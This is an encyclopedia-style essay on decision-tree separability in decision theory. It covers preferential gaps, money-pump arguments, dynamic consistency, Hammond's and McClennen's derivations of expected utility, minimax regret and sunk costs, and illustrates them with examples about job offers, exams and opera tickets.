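# Decision-tree separability: may a rational choice depend on branches that can no longer be reached?

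## Decision trees, preferential gaps and money pumps

Decision-tree separability is a principle in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose given what it wants and believes. According to this principle, when an agent makes a series of choices, what it may rationally choose at each point depends only on the options it can still reach, not on those it turned down earlier. This causes no problems for agents who can rank every option against every other and whose preferences otherwise fit the standard theory, but it can for agents who cannot rank every option.

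A person has two job offers. Job A is at a law firm, and job B is playing the clarinet in an orchestra. (*Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* uses nearly the same pair, a career in law and a career as a clarinettist.) She has thought it over and prefers neither job to the other. She is not indifferent between them either, because a slightly lower salary at the law firm would not make her prefer the orchestra. A⁻ denotes job A with $100 less pay.

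At node 1 she can sign for job A, which ends the process, or move on. If she moves on, the offer of A lapses and she chooses between A⁻ and B at node 2. She knows all this before she starts.

Suppose she moves on and then picks A⁻. Neither choice went against her preferences. Moving on kept B within reach, and she does not prefer A to B. She then picked A⁻ over B, which she does not prefer to A⁻. But she does prefer A to A⁻, and she could have had A by signing at once, so she has lost $100 and got nothing for it.

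Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls this tree the Single-Souring Money Pump. Someone who holds A can swap it for B, and can then swap B for A⁻. The same structure also occurs outside trade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) retells a case from the philosopher John Broome, in which God commands Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac and Abraham can find no common measure for obeying God and saving his child. He sets out for the mountain, then turns back at its foot, and each choice seems defensible. Yet turning back there is plainly worse than never having set out, because by then he has damaged the trust between father and son.

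### What a decision tree contains

A decision tree is a diagram of a problem like this one. The agent chooses which branch to follow at each choice node, while some event determines the branch at each chance node. Each path ends in a final outcome, which Gustafsson defines as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. The job-seeker's tree has two choice nodes, no chance nodes and three outcomes.

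We can add a chance node by supposing that, after she moves on, the orchestra draws lots between her and another player at even odds. If she wins, she can choose between A⁻ and B, and if she loses, only A⁻ is left. If she moves on and takes B when she can, she now has an even chance of B and of A⁻. Decision theorists call a probability distribution over final outcomes a prospect. A job she is certain to get is also a prospect, with a single possible outcome.

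A plan specifies what to choose at every choice node that the agent can reach while following it. "Moving on and taking B whenever possible" is a plan in this sense. The original tree without the draw has three plans: sign for A; move on and take A⁻; move on and take B. The first doesn't specify a choice at node 2, because an agent who follows it never gets there.

One could list the three plans in a table with their prospects and ask which is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* treats how such a table relates to the tree as an open and rather controversial question. The important difference here is that the table leaves out the order of events. The table lists both A and A⁻, and A is better, but A is no longer available when the person reaches node 2 of the tree and has to choose between A⁻ and B.

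### Telling a gap from indifference

The standard account of rational preference is Expected Utility Theory, on which an agent prefers prospects in line with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their outcomes. One of the axioms behind it is Completeness: of any two prospects, at least one is at least as preferred as the other. With X ≿ Y for "X is at least as preferred as Y", two prospects can stand in these relations:

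- X ≻ Y (X is preferred): X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not.
- X ∼ Y (indifference): both hold.
- X ∥ Y (a preferential gap): neither holds.

Completeness rules out the last. If the job-seeker's preferences are rational as they stand, then Completeness is not a requirement of rationality.

Doubts about the axiom are old. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who called it "perhaps the most questionable" of all the axioms of utility theory. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports that its defenders often reply that people do eventually make choices. But the job-seeker's choice of a job is little evidence that she ranked the options, since she may have run out of time or tossed a coin. A better defence is that the axiom requires less than it seems to. Gustafsson understands a preference as a disposition to arrive at a ranking if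 one were to compare the two options, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums. On this view, nobody needs to have already formed an opinion on every pair of careers. However, the job-seeker has compared her options and still has not ranked them.

How could anyone tell her gap from indifference? The formal definitions do not help much, since both relations are symmetrical. Gustafsson points out that if one took an agent who satisfies Expected Utility Theory and relabelled all its indifferences as gaps, the agent would be no more exploitable than before. The label needs some practical consequence, and the usual one is a test with a small change. Call a prospect a souring of X if it is certainly worse than X in one respect that the agent cares about and is otherwise just like it. A⁻ is a souring of A. If the job-seeker were indifferent between A and B, taking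 $100 off A should tip her towards B. It does not, so her preferences are

A ≻ A⁻, A ∥ B, A⁻ ∥ B.

The test works just as well with improvements. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Kay finds neither a six-day beach holiday with her children nor a two-month course in oil painting better than the other, and she still finds neither better when the holiday is extended to seven days.

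A common way to model such a person is to suppose that she is undecided between several complete rankings and prefers one option to another only where the rankings agree. Suppose one of the job-seeker's rankings puts B above A and A above A⁻, and the other puts A above A⁻ and A⁻ above B. She then prefers A to A⁻ but has no preference between B and either of them, because the $100 difference between A and A⁻ is too small to make the rankings agree about B.

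The test has critics. It relies on the step "if A and B are level, and A beats A⁻, then B beats A⁻", which is an instance of transitivity (the requirement that rankings carry over from one pair to the next). Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, argues that if we assume Completeness instead, the same reactions show that transitivity fails. On his view, the test reveals a gap only to someone who already has an independent reason to give up Completeness. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out the exact conditions under which tests of this family reveal incompleteness, and add that the results need not be a problem for rational choice.

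Raleigh seems right that the test cannot settle which axiom has to go, but this may not matter much for what happens in the two-node tree. Some people would say they are indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and still indifferent if the Boston trip cost them a dollar. Gustafsson answers that this kind of indifference exposes them to the same losses as a gap does, because the insensitivity to sourings leads to the lost $100, whatever one calls it. He therefore treats insensitivity to some sourings as part of what "preferential gap" means. He does make one substantive assumption, that the insensitivity runs in both directions, so if a small pay cut at the law firm leaves the job-seeker's comparison unsettled, some small cut at the orchestra would too.

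### What a money pump is meant to prove

A money pump is a sequence of offers, known to the agent, in which she ends up paying for something she could have kept for free. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational. The argument needs two premises. The first is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free. The second is that if having certain preferences would force an agent into irrationality in some possible situation, then those preferences are irrational in every situation. Gustafsson bases the second premise on the idea that there is no rational luck. Whether the job-seeker is rational should not depend on whether she happens to meet an exploiter, so it is no objection that most people never will.

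The word "known" matters in the definition because, as Rabinowicz observes in *Money Pump with Foresight*, a perfectly rational person can lose out to an opponent who knows more. Such a loss doesn't show that the person is irrational, so the agent must see the whole tree in advance, as the job-seeker does. The complaint is about the pattern of preferences that led her into the loss, not her choice at any particular node, which may be the best one open to her given what she wants.

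Philosophers disagree about how much a successful money pump would prove. Rabinowicz himself doubts that exploitability is enough to show irrationality. He compares it to the case of someone who has good grounds to expect that brainwashing will leave her unduly sceptical about some proposition. Her present probabilities rightly allow for this, yet a bookmaker can use them to sell her a series of bets that loses whatever happens. If well-grounded beliefs can be exploitable, perhaps well-grounded preferences can be too. This worry has some force for the job-seeker, whose gap reflects a real difficulty in comparing two lives. *There are no coherence theorems* makes the related point that money-pump arguments, unlike mathematical theorems about utility, always need substantive assumptions, which may be false.

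### The cyclic pump, with and without foresight

The best-known money pump exploits preferences that run in a circle. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first example in 1955. It is also about jobs, so for now the letters stand for three university contracts. A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, each time accepting slightly less money for more prestige. But he prefers C to A, because the difference in pay between them is large.

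He starts with contract A. The dean offers him C for A, and he accepts. The dean then offers him B for C, and he accepts again. Finally, the dean offers to return A in exchange for B and a $20 fee. He prefers A to B, presumably by some margin, so if the fee is small enough, he also prefers A⁻, which now means contract A less $20, to B. He accepts, and so has paid $20 to end up with the contract he started with.

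This candidate is myopic, meaning that he treats each offer as if it were his only choice. Naive choice is a little better, because a naive agent considers all the available plans. He then starts on one that looks best, without asking whether he will stick to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Ulysses, who would most like to hear the Sirens and then sail home. A naive Ulysses sets off to do this without being tied to his ship, but once he hears the Sirens he stays on their island for good.

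The real Ulysses has himself tied to the mast because he predicts what he would do otherwise. This is sophisticated choice, and its method is backward induction. The chooser works out what he would choose at the last node, treats that as settled, and reasons back to the first. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, apply this method to the cyclic pump. At the third offer the candidate would take A⁻ over B. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave him with A⁻, while refusing it would leave him with C. He prefers C to A, and so to A⁻ as well, so he would refuse. That makes the first offer a choice between C and A, and he takes C. The standard pump fails against him because he makes one trade, pays nothing and ends with something he prefers to what he had.

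Later versions also work against agents with foresight. Rabinowicz built one in which the exploiter repeats every offer that the agent refuses. In the simplest, from Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, the dean first offers A⁻ for A, then B for A if the candidate refuses, then C for A if he refuses again. At the last offer the candidate would take C. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and he would take B. So the first offer is in effect a choice between A⁻ and B, and he pays the $20 at once. This version also avoids a standard objection to backward induction, that it assumes agents trust their own rationality even at nodes they could have reached only by acting irrationally. Here each recommended move ends the sequence, and the candidate needs to trust himself only at nodes he could reach rationally.

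### Back to the two jobs

A money pump like this last one is forcing: given the agent's preferences, rationality requires every step towards the loss. The job-seeker's tree is non-forcing. Neither of her steps seems irrational, but at least at node 2, nothing requires her to take A⁻; she could just as well join the orchestra. An exploiter therefore couldn't count on a profit, since he might only trade B for A and make no money. The tree also supports a weaker criticism of the job-seeker, because her preferences merely allow her to take the loss, while the professor's compel him to waste money.

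Backward induction gives her little guidance, because she cannot predict what she would choose at node 2. She has a preferential gap between A⁻ and B, so she can rule out neither, and it is unclear what she should conclude from that at node 1. Naive choice does worse, because it allows her to end up with A⁻. At node 1 she rejects the plan that leads to A⁻, because A is available and she prefers it. The plans that lead to A and to B are both acceptable, so she may set off for B. But when she reaches node 2 and reconsiders her plans, A is no longer available. Her only reason for rejecting A⁻ was that she could have A instead, so A⁻ is now acceptable.

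If she may take into account at node 2 that she turned down A, she has a reason to pass over A⁻ and take the orchestra job, B, even though she does not prefer B to A⁻. Decision-tree separability implies that she may not take this into account. She is then in the same position as someone to whom the law firm never made the better offer, and A⁻ is as open to her as B.

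## What decision-tree separability requires

In Gustafsson's formulation of decision-tree separability, an option's rationality "does not depend on other parts of the decision tree" than those the agent can still reach. He credits the principle to the philosopher Edward McClennen, who proposed it in a 1988 paper and again in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990).

Most writers would say that each option is either rationally permitted or irrational. Gustafsson thinks that preferential gaps are an exception. On his view, someone with a gap between two options is not rationally permitted to choose either, but is not irrational if she does. Nothing below depends on this, so "acceptable" will mean "not irrational".

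### The subtree test

There is a simple way to check whether a way of choosing satisfies separability. Take any node of a tree, remove everything the agent can no longer reach, and present the rest as a problem of its own. The same options must be acceptable as before. The economist Peter Hammond, in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1992), compares the part that remains to a gardener's cutting. In symbols, let C(T, n) be the set of acceptable options at node n of tree T, and let T(n) be the subtree that starts at n. Separability requires that, for every tree and every choice node in it,

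C(T, n) = C(T(n), n).

At node 2, the job-seeker has refused A and chooses between A⁻ and B. Suppose a second person has the same preferences and information but never had the better law offer, and she is offered A⁻ and B on the same morning. The second person prefers neither job to the other, so she may accept either. By the subtree test, the job-seeker may accept either too. If the job-seeker has to pass over A⁻ because she refused A, separability fails.

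The test does not settle which options are acceptable, so an agent who always took the worst available option would pass. It also lets an agent look ahead. At node 1 the job-seeker can still reach every part of the tree, so her first choice may depend on all of it.

### Doing what one planned

Separability is easy to confuse with dynamic consistency, which requires an agent to carry out the plan she adopted unless she learns something new or makes a slip. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, illustrates dynamic consistency with Hammond's example of a man who would most like to take an addictive drug for a while and then stop. His second choice is never to start, and his last is to become an addict. But he knows that once he has started, he will prefer carrying on to stopping. If he is naive, he starts, planning to stop, and then doesn't.

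This man is dynamically inconsistent, but he has not violated separability. Anyone with his new preferences who faced only the choice between stopping and carrying on would also carry on. If he predicts that he would carry on and never starts, he satisfies both dynamic consistency and separability.

Dynamic consistency has to mean more than acting in line with some plan. Lotito points out that every series of choices carries out some plan, so nobody could violate that requirement. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence*, give McClennen's more exact version. The plans that are acceptable at the start and lead through a given node must prescribe, from that node onwards, exactly what is acceptable once the agent gets there.

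The job-seeker has two acceptable plans, one leading to A and the other to B, and only the plan leading to B goes through node 2. Dynamic consistency therefore requires that B be the only acceptable option at node 2, but separability requires that A⁻ be acceptable there too. She can't satisfy both as long as she judges her plans this way. If she rejects A⁻, she is dynamically consistent but violates separability, which is the reverse of what the naive drug-taker does.

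### Choosing a whole plan and choosing step by step

A further principle is that it should make no difference whether an agent picks a complete plan from a list or makes her choices one at a time. Gustafsson finds a version of this principle in Hammond's work and states it as Normal-Form Consequentialism. An agent follows a plan from a node if and only if she would pick its prospect in a direct choice between the prospects of all the plans available at that node. Gustafsson notes that separability is weaker. Both principles confine the comparison to plans that are still available, but Normal-Form Consequentialism adds that the order of the choices is irrelevant.

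Huntley and Troffaes give an abstract example that shows the difference. In a concrete version, a coin toss will send a woman to London or Paris, and she can rent or buy a flat in either city. She accepts only two plans: to rent in London and buy in Paris, or to buy in London and rent in Paris. Renting and buying are therefore both acceptable in each city. Both could also be acceptable if she faced either city's choice on its own, so separability may well hold. But if she waits until she arrives to decide, nothing rules out her renting in whichever city she reaches, a plan she rejected. Separate lists of acceptable options for each city can't express her view, because it is about how the two choices combine.

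### Hammond's consequentialism

In ethics, consequentialism is the view that only the consequences of an act make it right or wrong. Hammond uses the word for a precise condition on decision trees. Let F(T) be the set of prospects that an agent could obtain in tree T by following some plan. Let Φ(T) be the set of prospects that she could end up with if she made only acceptable choices. Hammond's consequentialism is the condition that

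if F(T) = F(T′), then Φ(T) = Φ(T′).

If two decision trees offer the same prospects, an agent must select the same ones in both, regardless of the number or order of the choices.

This is one of three axioms. The second requires the agent to have an answer for every finite decision tree. The third, "consistency in continuation subtrees", is the subtree test and not dynamic consistency, despite its name. Hammond considers it almost a tautology, since an agent who has reached a node faces only the subtree that starts there. Confusingly, other writers call the subtree test consequentialism. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung 2015) cites the economist Mark Machina, for whom consequentialism means snipping off the tree at the current node and throwing the rest away. So someone who "rejects consequentialism" in this literature may be rejecting only separability.

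The job-seeker's case shows how much stronger Hammond's condition is than separability. If she gets all three offers at once, she may take A or B but not A⁻, because A is better. Her two-node tree offers the same three prospects, so Hammond's consequentialism requires that A and B, but not A⁻, be possible outcomes there too. But by separability both A⁻ and B are acceptable at node 2. If signing for A is the only acceptable choice at node 1, she always ends up with A. If moving on is the only acceptable choice, she ends up with A⁻ or B. If both are acceptable, she could end up with any of the three. None of these patterns meets Hammond's requirement, so nobody with her preferences can satisfy both conditions. Separability alone allows all three patterns.

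Hammond proves that an agent who satisfies his three axioms must choose as if she had a complete and transitive ranking of all prospects. In a later paper, *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), he notes that this rules out incomparable consequences.

However, in that paper completeness follows almost directly from the definition of preference. Hammond counts one prospect as at least as preferred as another if choosing it from the pair would not be regrettable. At least one of the two choices must not be regrettable, so any two prospects are comparable. The job-seeker would regret neither job when choosing between A and B, so on this definition she is indifferent between them. She would also be indifferent between A⁻ and B. By transitivity she should then be indifferent between A and A⁻, but she isn't. So transitivity is what rules out her preferences here,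 and she could reasonably object that "indifferent" misdescribed her attitude from the start.

### How the independence axiom follows

The independence axiom is the most disputed part of Expected Utility Theory. Take two prospects p and q, and mix each of them with the same third prospect r in the same proportion. According to the axiom, this must not change how the agent ranks them:

p ≿ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≿ αq + (1 − α)r,

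for any r and any probability α greater than 0.

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, derived the axiom from his conditions on trees. In a small example of how this works, a woman gets water if a coin lands tails. In the early-choice tree, she has to pick a ticket before the toss, for either tea or coffee on heads. In the late-choice tree, the coin lands first, and she chooses between tea and coffee only if it lands heads.

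Both trees offer the same two prospects: an even chance of tea or water, and an even chance of coffee or water. By Hammond's consequentialism, she must choose the same prospect in both. After heads in the late-choice tree, she can reach only tea or coffee, so by separability she must choose between them as she would in a café. The tea ticket is therefore acceptable exactly when tea is acceptable in the café. The same reasoning works for any prospects and any odds, which gives the axiom.

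Hammond needs one more condition, continuity, to derive all of Expected Utility Theory. Without it, an agent could care first about the probability of her best outcome and consider the probability of the second-best only to break ties. Her preferences would satisfy independence, but no utility function would represent them.

McClennen breaks the argument into smaller steps. As Huntley and Troffaes restate it, his result uses separability, dynamic consistency and a principle called plan reduction. Under plan reduction, plans in a tree that have the same prospect are either all acceptable or all unacceptable. The two trees can be joined into a larger one, in which the woman first decides whether to choose her drink early or late. She then has four plans, two that give her tea on heads and two that give her coffee. By plan reduction, the two tea plans are both acceptable or both unacceptable,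 and the same holds for the two coffee plans. If only the tea plans are acceptable, then by dynamic consistency tea is the only acceptable choice later on, whether she picks a ticket or waits for the coin. By separability, tea would also be the only acceptable choice if she had faced just the tickets, or just the café. The argument is the same if only the coffee plans are acceptable, or if all four are.

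### What a critic can give up

Suppose the woman would choose tea in a café but prefers the coffee ticket. That would be odd with drinks, but many people have preferences of this form in the gambles devised by the economist Maurice Allais. The woman has to give up one of McClennen's three principles, and which one she gives up determines her style of choice.

- If she is naive, she plans to wait for the coin and then have coffee, but she switches to tea after heads. She gives up dynamic consistency.
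- If she is sophisticated, she predicts the switch and no longer treats "coffee after heads" as a plan open to her. The coffee ticket, which has the same prospect, remains acceptable. She gives up plan reduction.
- If she is resolute, she waits for the coin and has coffee because that was her plan. She gives up separability.

Huntley and Troffaes count both Machina and McClennen among those who give up separability and keep dynamic consistency. According to *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990), Machina complains that arguments like Hammond's assume what they are supposed to prove. Someone who rejects independence thinks the water on tails can affect how she ranks tea and coffee on heads. Separability assumes that it can't, at least once the coin has landed.

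This complaint is partly right, but it goes a little too far. The sophisticated chooser satisfies separability at every node and still violates independence, so the two principles are different. Machina can fairly say that his opponents need to give a separate reason for accepting separability.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma raises a different objection, discussed by Gustafsson, that the argument draws on two ideas of what it is to serve one's own ends. Backward induction makes sense if an agent aims at each moment to get the best of what is then open to her. Normal-Form Consequentialism makes sense if she aims to do well by the prospects that were open at the beginning. Neither idea supports both principles. Gustafsson replies that one can hold both, because they never conflict for agents who satisfy Expected Utility Theory, and that if someone's preferences force her to violate one of them,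 this counts against her preferences. The reply seems right, but only someone who already finds both standards compelling has reason to accept it.

### Subtree perfectness

Hammond's and McClennen's results both lead to a complete ranking, but Huntley and Troffaes show that separability can be stated even for people who don't have one. They start from a choice function, which picks at least one acceptable prospect from any finite set. The function need not come from a ranking and doesn't require probabilities or utilities.

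With a choice function, one can solve a tree by listing all its plans and keeping those whose prospects are acceptable. Huntley and Troffaes call this solution subtree perfect if what it prescribes from any node onward matches the result of solving the subtree at that node separately. They show that, given dynamic consistency, subtree perfectness amounts to McClennen's separability.

Here is a case where it fails. An agent prefers one bet to another only if it pays more whatever the weather:

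| Bet | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| X | $10 | $0 |
| Y | $0 | $5 |
| Z | $11 | $1 |

Suppose Z beats X, but Y is incomparable with both. An agent can take Z or move on to a choice between X and Y. If she solves the whole tree at once, she rules out X because Z beats it. That leaves Z and Y as permissible outcomes, and only Y at the later node. If she solves the later choice separately, both X and Y are permissible. This tree has the same structure as the job-seeker's, with Z in place of A, X in place of A⁻ and Y in place of B.

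Huntley and Troffaes prove that the solution is subtree perfect in every tree only if the choice function comes from a complete and transitive ranking and meets two other conditions, a version of independence and a technical one. The ranking requirement implies that if options are removed and some acceptable ones remain, exactly those must be acceptable in the smaller set. When A is removed from the job-seeker's set of A, A⁻ and B, B should therefore be the only acceptable option, but A⁻ becomes acceptable too.

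Half of the requirement still holds for her, since every acceptable plan continues with something that is acceptable in the subtree, as B is. The other half fails because A⁻ is acceptable in the subtree without belonging to any acceptable plan. The half that holds allows a generalised form of backward induction to find the right plans for many incomplete rankings, including the one over bets. But Huntley and Troffaes point out that an agent sticks to such a plan only by her own resolution, so this kind of solution may suit only people who can't change their minds, for example because they have instructed someone else to act for them.

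An agent can also keep both separability and the gaps in her preferences by deciding step by step. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld proposed, as Huntley and Troffaes mention, that she treat her own later choice among acceptable options as a chance event with unknown odds. At node 1, the job-seeker would compare A with getting either A⁻ or B at unknown odds. This satisfies separability by construction and does not require her to rank the two careers. So separability rules out incomplete preferences only together with further assumptions, such as Hammond's consequentialism or the premises of a money pump.

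### When the past matters

Separability is compatible with the usual examples of how earlier events affect what it is sensible to do now, though such effects may make it seem absurd at first.

Halpern and Leung mention someone who prefers one apple to two oranges. If she has just eaten five apples, she may well prefer the oranges, but her options are now different. She is choosing between a day with six apples and a day with five apples and two oranges. The apples she has already eaten are part of these final outcomes, which are at the ends of branches she can still reach. The outcomes therefore stay in the subtree when we cut it out.

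Separability also allows a choice to depend on what the agent has learned. In an example from Huntley and Troffaes, a man going for a walk in the Lake District can take a waterproof or leave it at home. The waterproof makes him 5 units better off if it rains and 5 units worse off if it stays dry, so he should take it if the chance of rain is above one half. He can also buy a newspaper with a forecast, for one unit. Once he has read it, the forecast is in the past, but it should still affect what he packs because it changes how likely he thinks rain is. To allow for this, Huntley and Troffaes attach to each subtree a record of the events that led to it, so that two subtrees of the same shape count as different problems if the agent has learned different things. Separability only requires that his choice not depend on what would have happened if the paper had predicted something else.

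A promise is a harder case. Suppose the job-seeker promised the conductor that she would join the orchestra if she turned down the better law offer. She then has a reason to choose B at node 2 that the woman with the two letters lacks. Hammond deals with such cases by including the commitment in the consequences. The job-seeker is choosing between A⁻ with a broken promise and B with a kept one, and anyone who faced those outcomes would have the same reason. A private plan doesn't change the outcomes in this way, at least if she doesn't care about keeping to it for its own sake. Dropping it breaks no promise to anyone, so she is still choosing between A⁻ and B.

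Outcomes can be described too finely. If "A⁻ after refusing A" may count as a different outcome from plain A⁻, any choice can be made to fit separability. Hammond concedes that his consequentialism becomes a tautology if one keeps adding to the consequences, and that it has content only once the set of relevant consequences is fixed. The same is true of separability, so its defenders also need some limit on how finely one may describe outcomes.

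These cases also show that separability allows agents to remember the past, though it is often misread as assuming they have no memory. An agent needs her memory to know how many apples she has eaten, what the forecast was and whom she has made promises to. In a money pump she also knows the whole tree from the start. The job-seeker may remember the better law offer, but under separability, having once had it is not a reason to choose B over A⁻, much as money already spent is not a reason to sit through a bad film.

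### Regret over forgone options

Some ways of choosing do violate separability, and Halpern and Leung study one of them. It is a version of minimax regret, a rule for people who cannot assign probabilities to the possible states of the world. The regret of a plan in a given state is the difference between what it pays and the most that any plan on the menu would have paid in that state:

regret of f in state s = (highest payoff in s of any plan on the menu) − (payoff of f in s).

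The agent chooses the plan whose worst regret is smallest. When she makes several choices in a row, she has to decide whether the menu includes only the plans she can still carry out or also forgone plans, which she ruled out by her earlier choices.

Halpern and Leung's example is a student with an exam in two days, which may be hard or easy. She can study on both days, play today and study tomorrow, or play on both days. Their conditions on the payoffs allow the following numbers:

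| Plan | Hard exam | Easy exam |
|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 26 | 0 |
| Play, then study | 10 | 10 |
| Play both days | 5 | 20 |

On the first day all three plans are available, so the best possible payoffs are 26 if the exam is hard and 20 if it is easy. The worst regret is 20 for studying on both days, 16 for playing and then studying, and 21 for playing on both days. She therefore plays, and intends to study the next day.

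Suppose on the second day she considers only what she can still do. The best payoff for a hard exam is now 10. Studying has a worst regret of 10, because the exam may be easy, while playing has a worst regret of 5, so she plays again. Halpern and Leung offer this as an explanation of procrastination. If she instead keeps the forgone plan of studying on both days on her menu, the worst regrets are still 16 for studying and 21 for playing, and she studies as she intended.

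Keeping the forgone plan violates separability. Suppose a classmate had to spend the first day on a school trip, which she enjoyed as much as a day of play. She now has the same two options with the same payoffs and knows no more about the exam. Studying on both days was never an option for her, so by the same rule she should play. The rule therefore gives the two students different answers even though their subtrees are identical.

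Halpern and Leung suggest that it is more rational to keep forgone plans on the menu. They prove that an agent who does so, and who learns nothing new along the way, never abandons a plan that she considered best and can still carry out. If she does learn something, this guarantee holds only if her beliefs satisfy further conditions. But a student can also avoid procrastination without keeping forgone plans on the menu. If she is sophisticated, she predicts on the first day that she would play on the second, so she knows that she can't count on playing and then studying. With that plan ruled out, the worst regret is 20 for studying on both days and 21 for playing on both, so she starts studying at once. Foresight does not always help, though, because with slightly different numbers she would play on both days.

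Halpern and Leung use a pair of trees to show that a regret minimiser cannot, in general, carry out her best initial plan without violating separability. In both trees the agent starts by going left or right, and the options and payoffs that follow going left are the same in both. Yet the best initial plan in one tree is to go left and then right, while in the other it is to go left twice.

The student's problem can serve as the first tree, with playing as "left" and studying as "right". The second tree replaces the plan of studying on both days with a two-day trip that is worth 0 if the exam is hard and 26 if it is easy. The best possible payoffs are now 10 if the exam is hard and 26 if it is easy. Playing and then studying has a worst regret of 16, playing on both days 6, and the trip 10, so the best plan is to play on both days. After one day of play, the student has the same two options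 in both trees, but to follow her best plan she must study in the first and play in the second. If she ignores what she gave up, she has to do the same in both, even if she remembers which tree she is in, and so will abandon her plan in at least one of them.

In a variant of the job-seeker's problem, the first offer comes from the orchestra instead of the law firm and pays $100 more than B. She has a preferential gap between this offer and A⁻. She turns the offer down and then chooses between A⁻ and B, as before. This time B, not A⁻, is worse than the offer she refused. To avoid ending up with a worse version of what she refused, she must take the law job here and the orchestra job in the original tree, although the two offers in front of her are the same. Under separability, she may take either job in both trees.

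## Reasons to ignore options that can no longer be reached

Once the job-seeker has turned down job A, she can only have A⁻ or B. It may seem obvious that she should compare only those two. The simplest argument for ignoring A is that the lost offer is like money she has already spent.

### Lost offers and sunk costs

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that someone has spent and can't recover. Economists usually consider it irrational to let sunk costs affect a decision. If lost options are like sunk costs, we can argue for separability as follows:

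1. Nothing the agent can do now will bring back an option she has turned down.
2. If nothing she can do now will bring something back, its loss gives her no reason to choose one way rather than another.
3. So an option she has turned down gives her no reason to choose one way rather than another.

The first premise is true by definition, but some philosophers reject the second. Doody, in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, gives the example of a man who paid $100 for an opera ticket two weeks ago. On the night, he would rather stay at home, and he would do so without hesitation if he had found the ticket in the street. But because he paid for it, he feels he ought to go. His problem has the same structure as the job-seeker's. Staying at home without ever having bought the ticket corresponds to A, staying at home $100 poorer to A⁻, and going to the opera to B. Doody says that the man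 honours a sunk cost if he goes but would have stayed at home had his problem begun that evening, with everything else the same. Doody notes that this appears to violate separability.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly defends some choices of this kind in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004). According to Crooked Timber's *Sunk Costs* (2004), his main idea is that the value of an action depends partly on what happens later, so what we do now can redeem what we did before. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes one of his examples, in which other people have made great sacrifices for a good cause. One might prefer that their sacrifices not be in vain, which is a reason to carry on with the cause.

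Kelly's defence seems to cover only some cases in which someone merely turned down an option. Suppose the job-seeker gave up A to become a musician. She could then see giving up the law firm's better offer as a sacrifice, which would be in vain if she went to the law firm after all. But if she gave up A just to keep her options open, she made no sacrifice that taking the orchestra job could redeem.

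Doody's own defence goes further. He starts from the fact that people feel the pull of sunk costs only sometimes. A camper who has rented an expensive raincoat doesn't wear it when the sun shines. Similarly, a man might ask the opera's ticket office to change a $1,000 bill and find too late that one of the ten $100 bills is really a ticket. He wouldn't feel obliged to go to the opera, even though he has lost the same $100 as a man who bought a ticket on purpose.

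Doody's explanation is that we want to be able to tell a plausible story in which our choices worked out well. In his terms, a person suffers "diachronic misfortune" if her choices led to an outcome she considers worse than one she could have had by choosing differently. If the man with the ticket stays at home, he has obviously wasted $100, but if he goes, people may believe that he wanted to see the opera all along. Nobody would believe that the camper wanted to wear a raincoat in the sun. Doody thinks this desire is reasonable for social creatures. People look for partners who are predictable and successful, so those who hid their failures did better, and we have come to want to hide our failures for its own sake.

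Diachronic misfortune requires only that a better outcome was available, not that anyone paid for anything, so Doody's defence applies to the job-seeker too. If she took A⁻, anyone who knew about the first offer could see that she had lost $100. If she took B, she could truthfully say that things had worked out, since she doesn't prefer A to B, whereas the man at the opera has to hide that he would rather be at home with his money.

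Even so, neither defence refutes separability. Both appeal to what the agent wants now, either that a sacrifice not be in vain or that her past choices look sensible. Such a wish, like a promise, is part of the final outcomes. Doody accepts that she therefore faces different outcomes from someone who never had the first offer. He also concedes that honouring sunk costs is irrational for someone who mainly wants to make as much money as possible. So if the job-seeker cares only about the work and the pay, neither Doody nor Kelly gives her a reason to pass over A⁻.

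The sunk-cost argument has a different weakness. The man with the ticket seems foolish because he spoils his evening for money he has already lost. The job-seeker also lets the past affect her choice, but she loses nothing by passing over A⁻, because she doesn't prefer it to B. The business school IESE describes a related argument by the psychologists Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie, in *Choices without preferences*. They suggest that people who stick to an earlier choice may have incomplete preferences, and that sticking to it can be a rational way to stay consistent. The usual warnings about sunk costs therefore support separability mainly for agents who prefer one of the remaining options, and much less in cases of preferential gaps, where the principle is more controversial.

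### What the agent cares about now

A better argument for separability starts from the definition of a final outcome, which includes everything the agent cares about. If the job-seeker would be embarrassed to earn $100 less than she could have, the embarrassment is part of A⁻. Her preferences between the outcomes she can still reach therefore already reflect everything that matters to her, and the lost options give her no further reason to choose one way or the other. Gustafsson assumes something similar when he says that only the agent's preference between the options still open to her should guide her choice.

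Separability needs a limit on how finely one may describe outcomes. Otherwise, "A⁻ after refusing A" could always count as a different outcome from plain A⁻. Kauppinen's *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* uses a limit proposed by John Broome, that it is not rational to prefer one alternative to another unless they differ in some good or bad respect.

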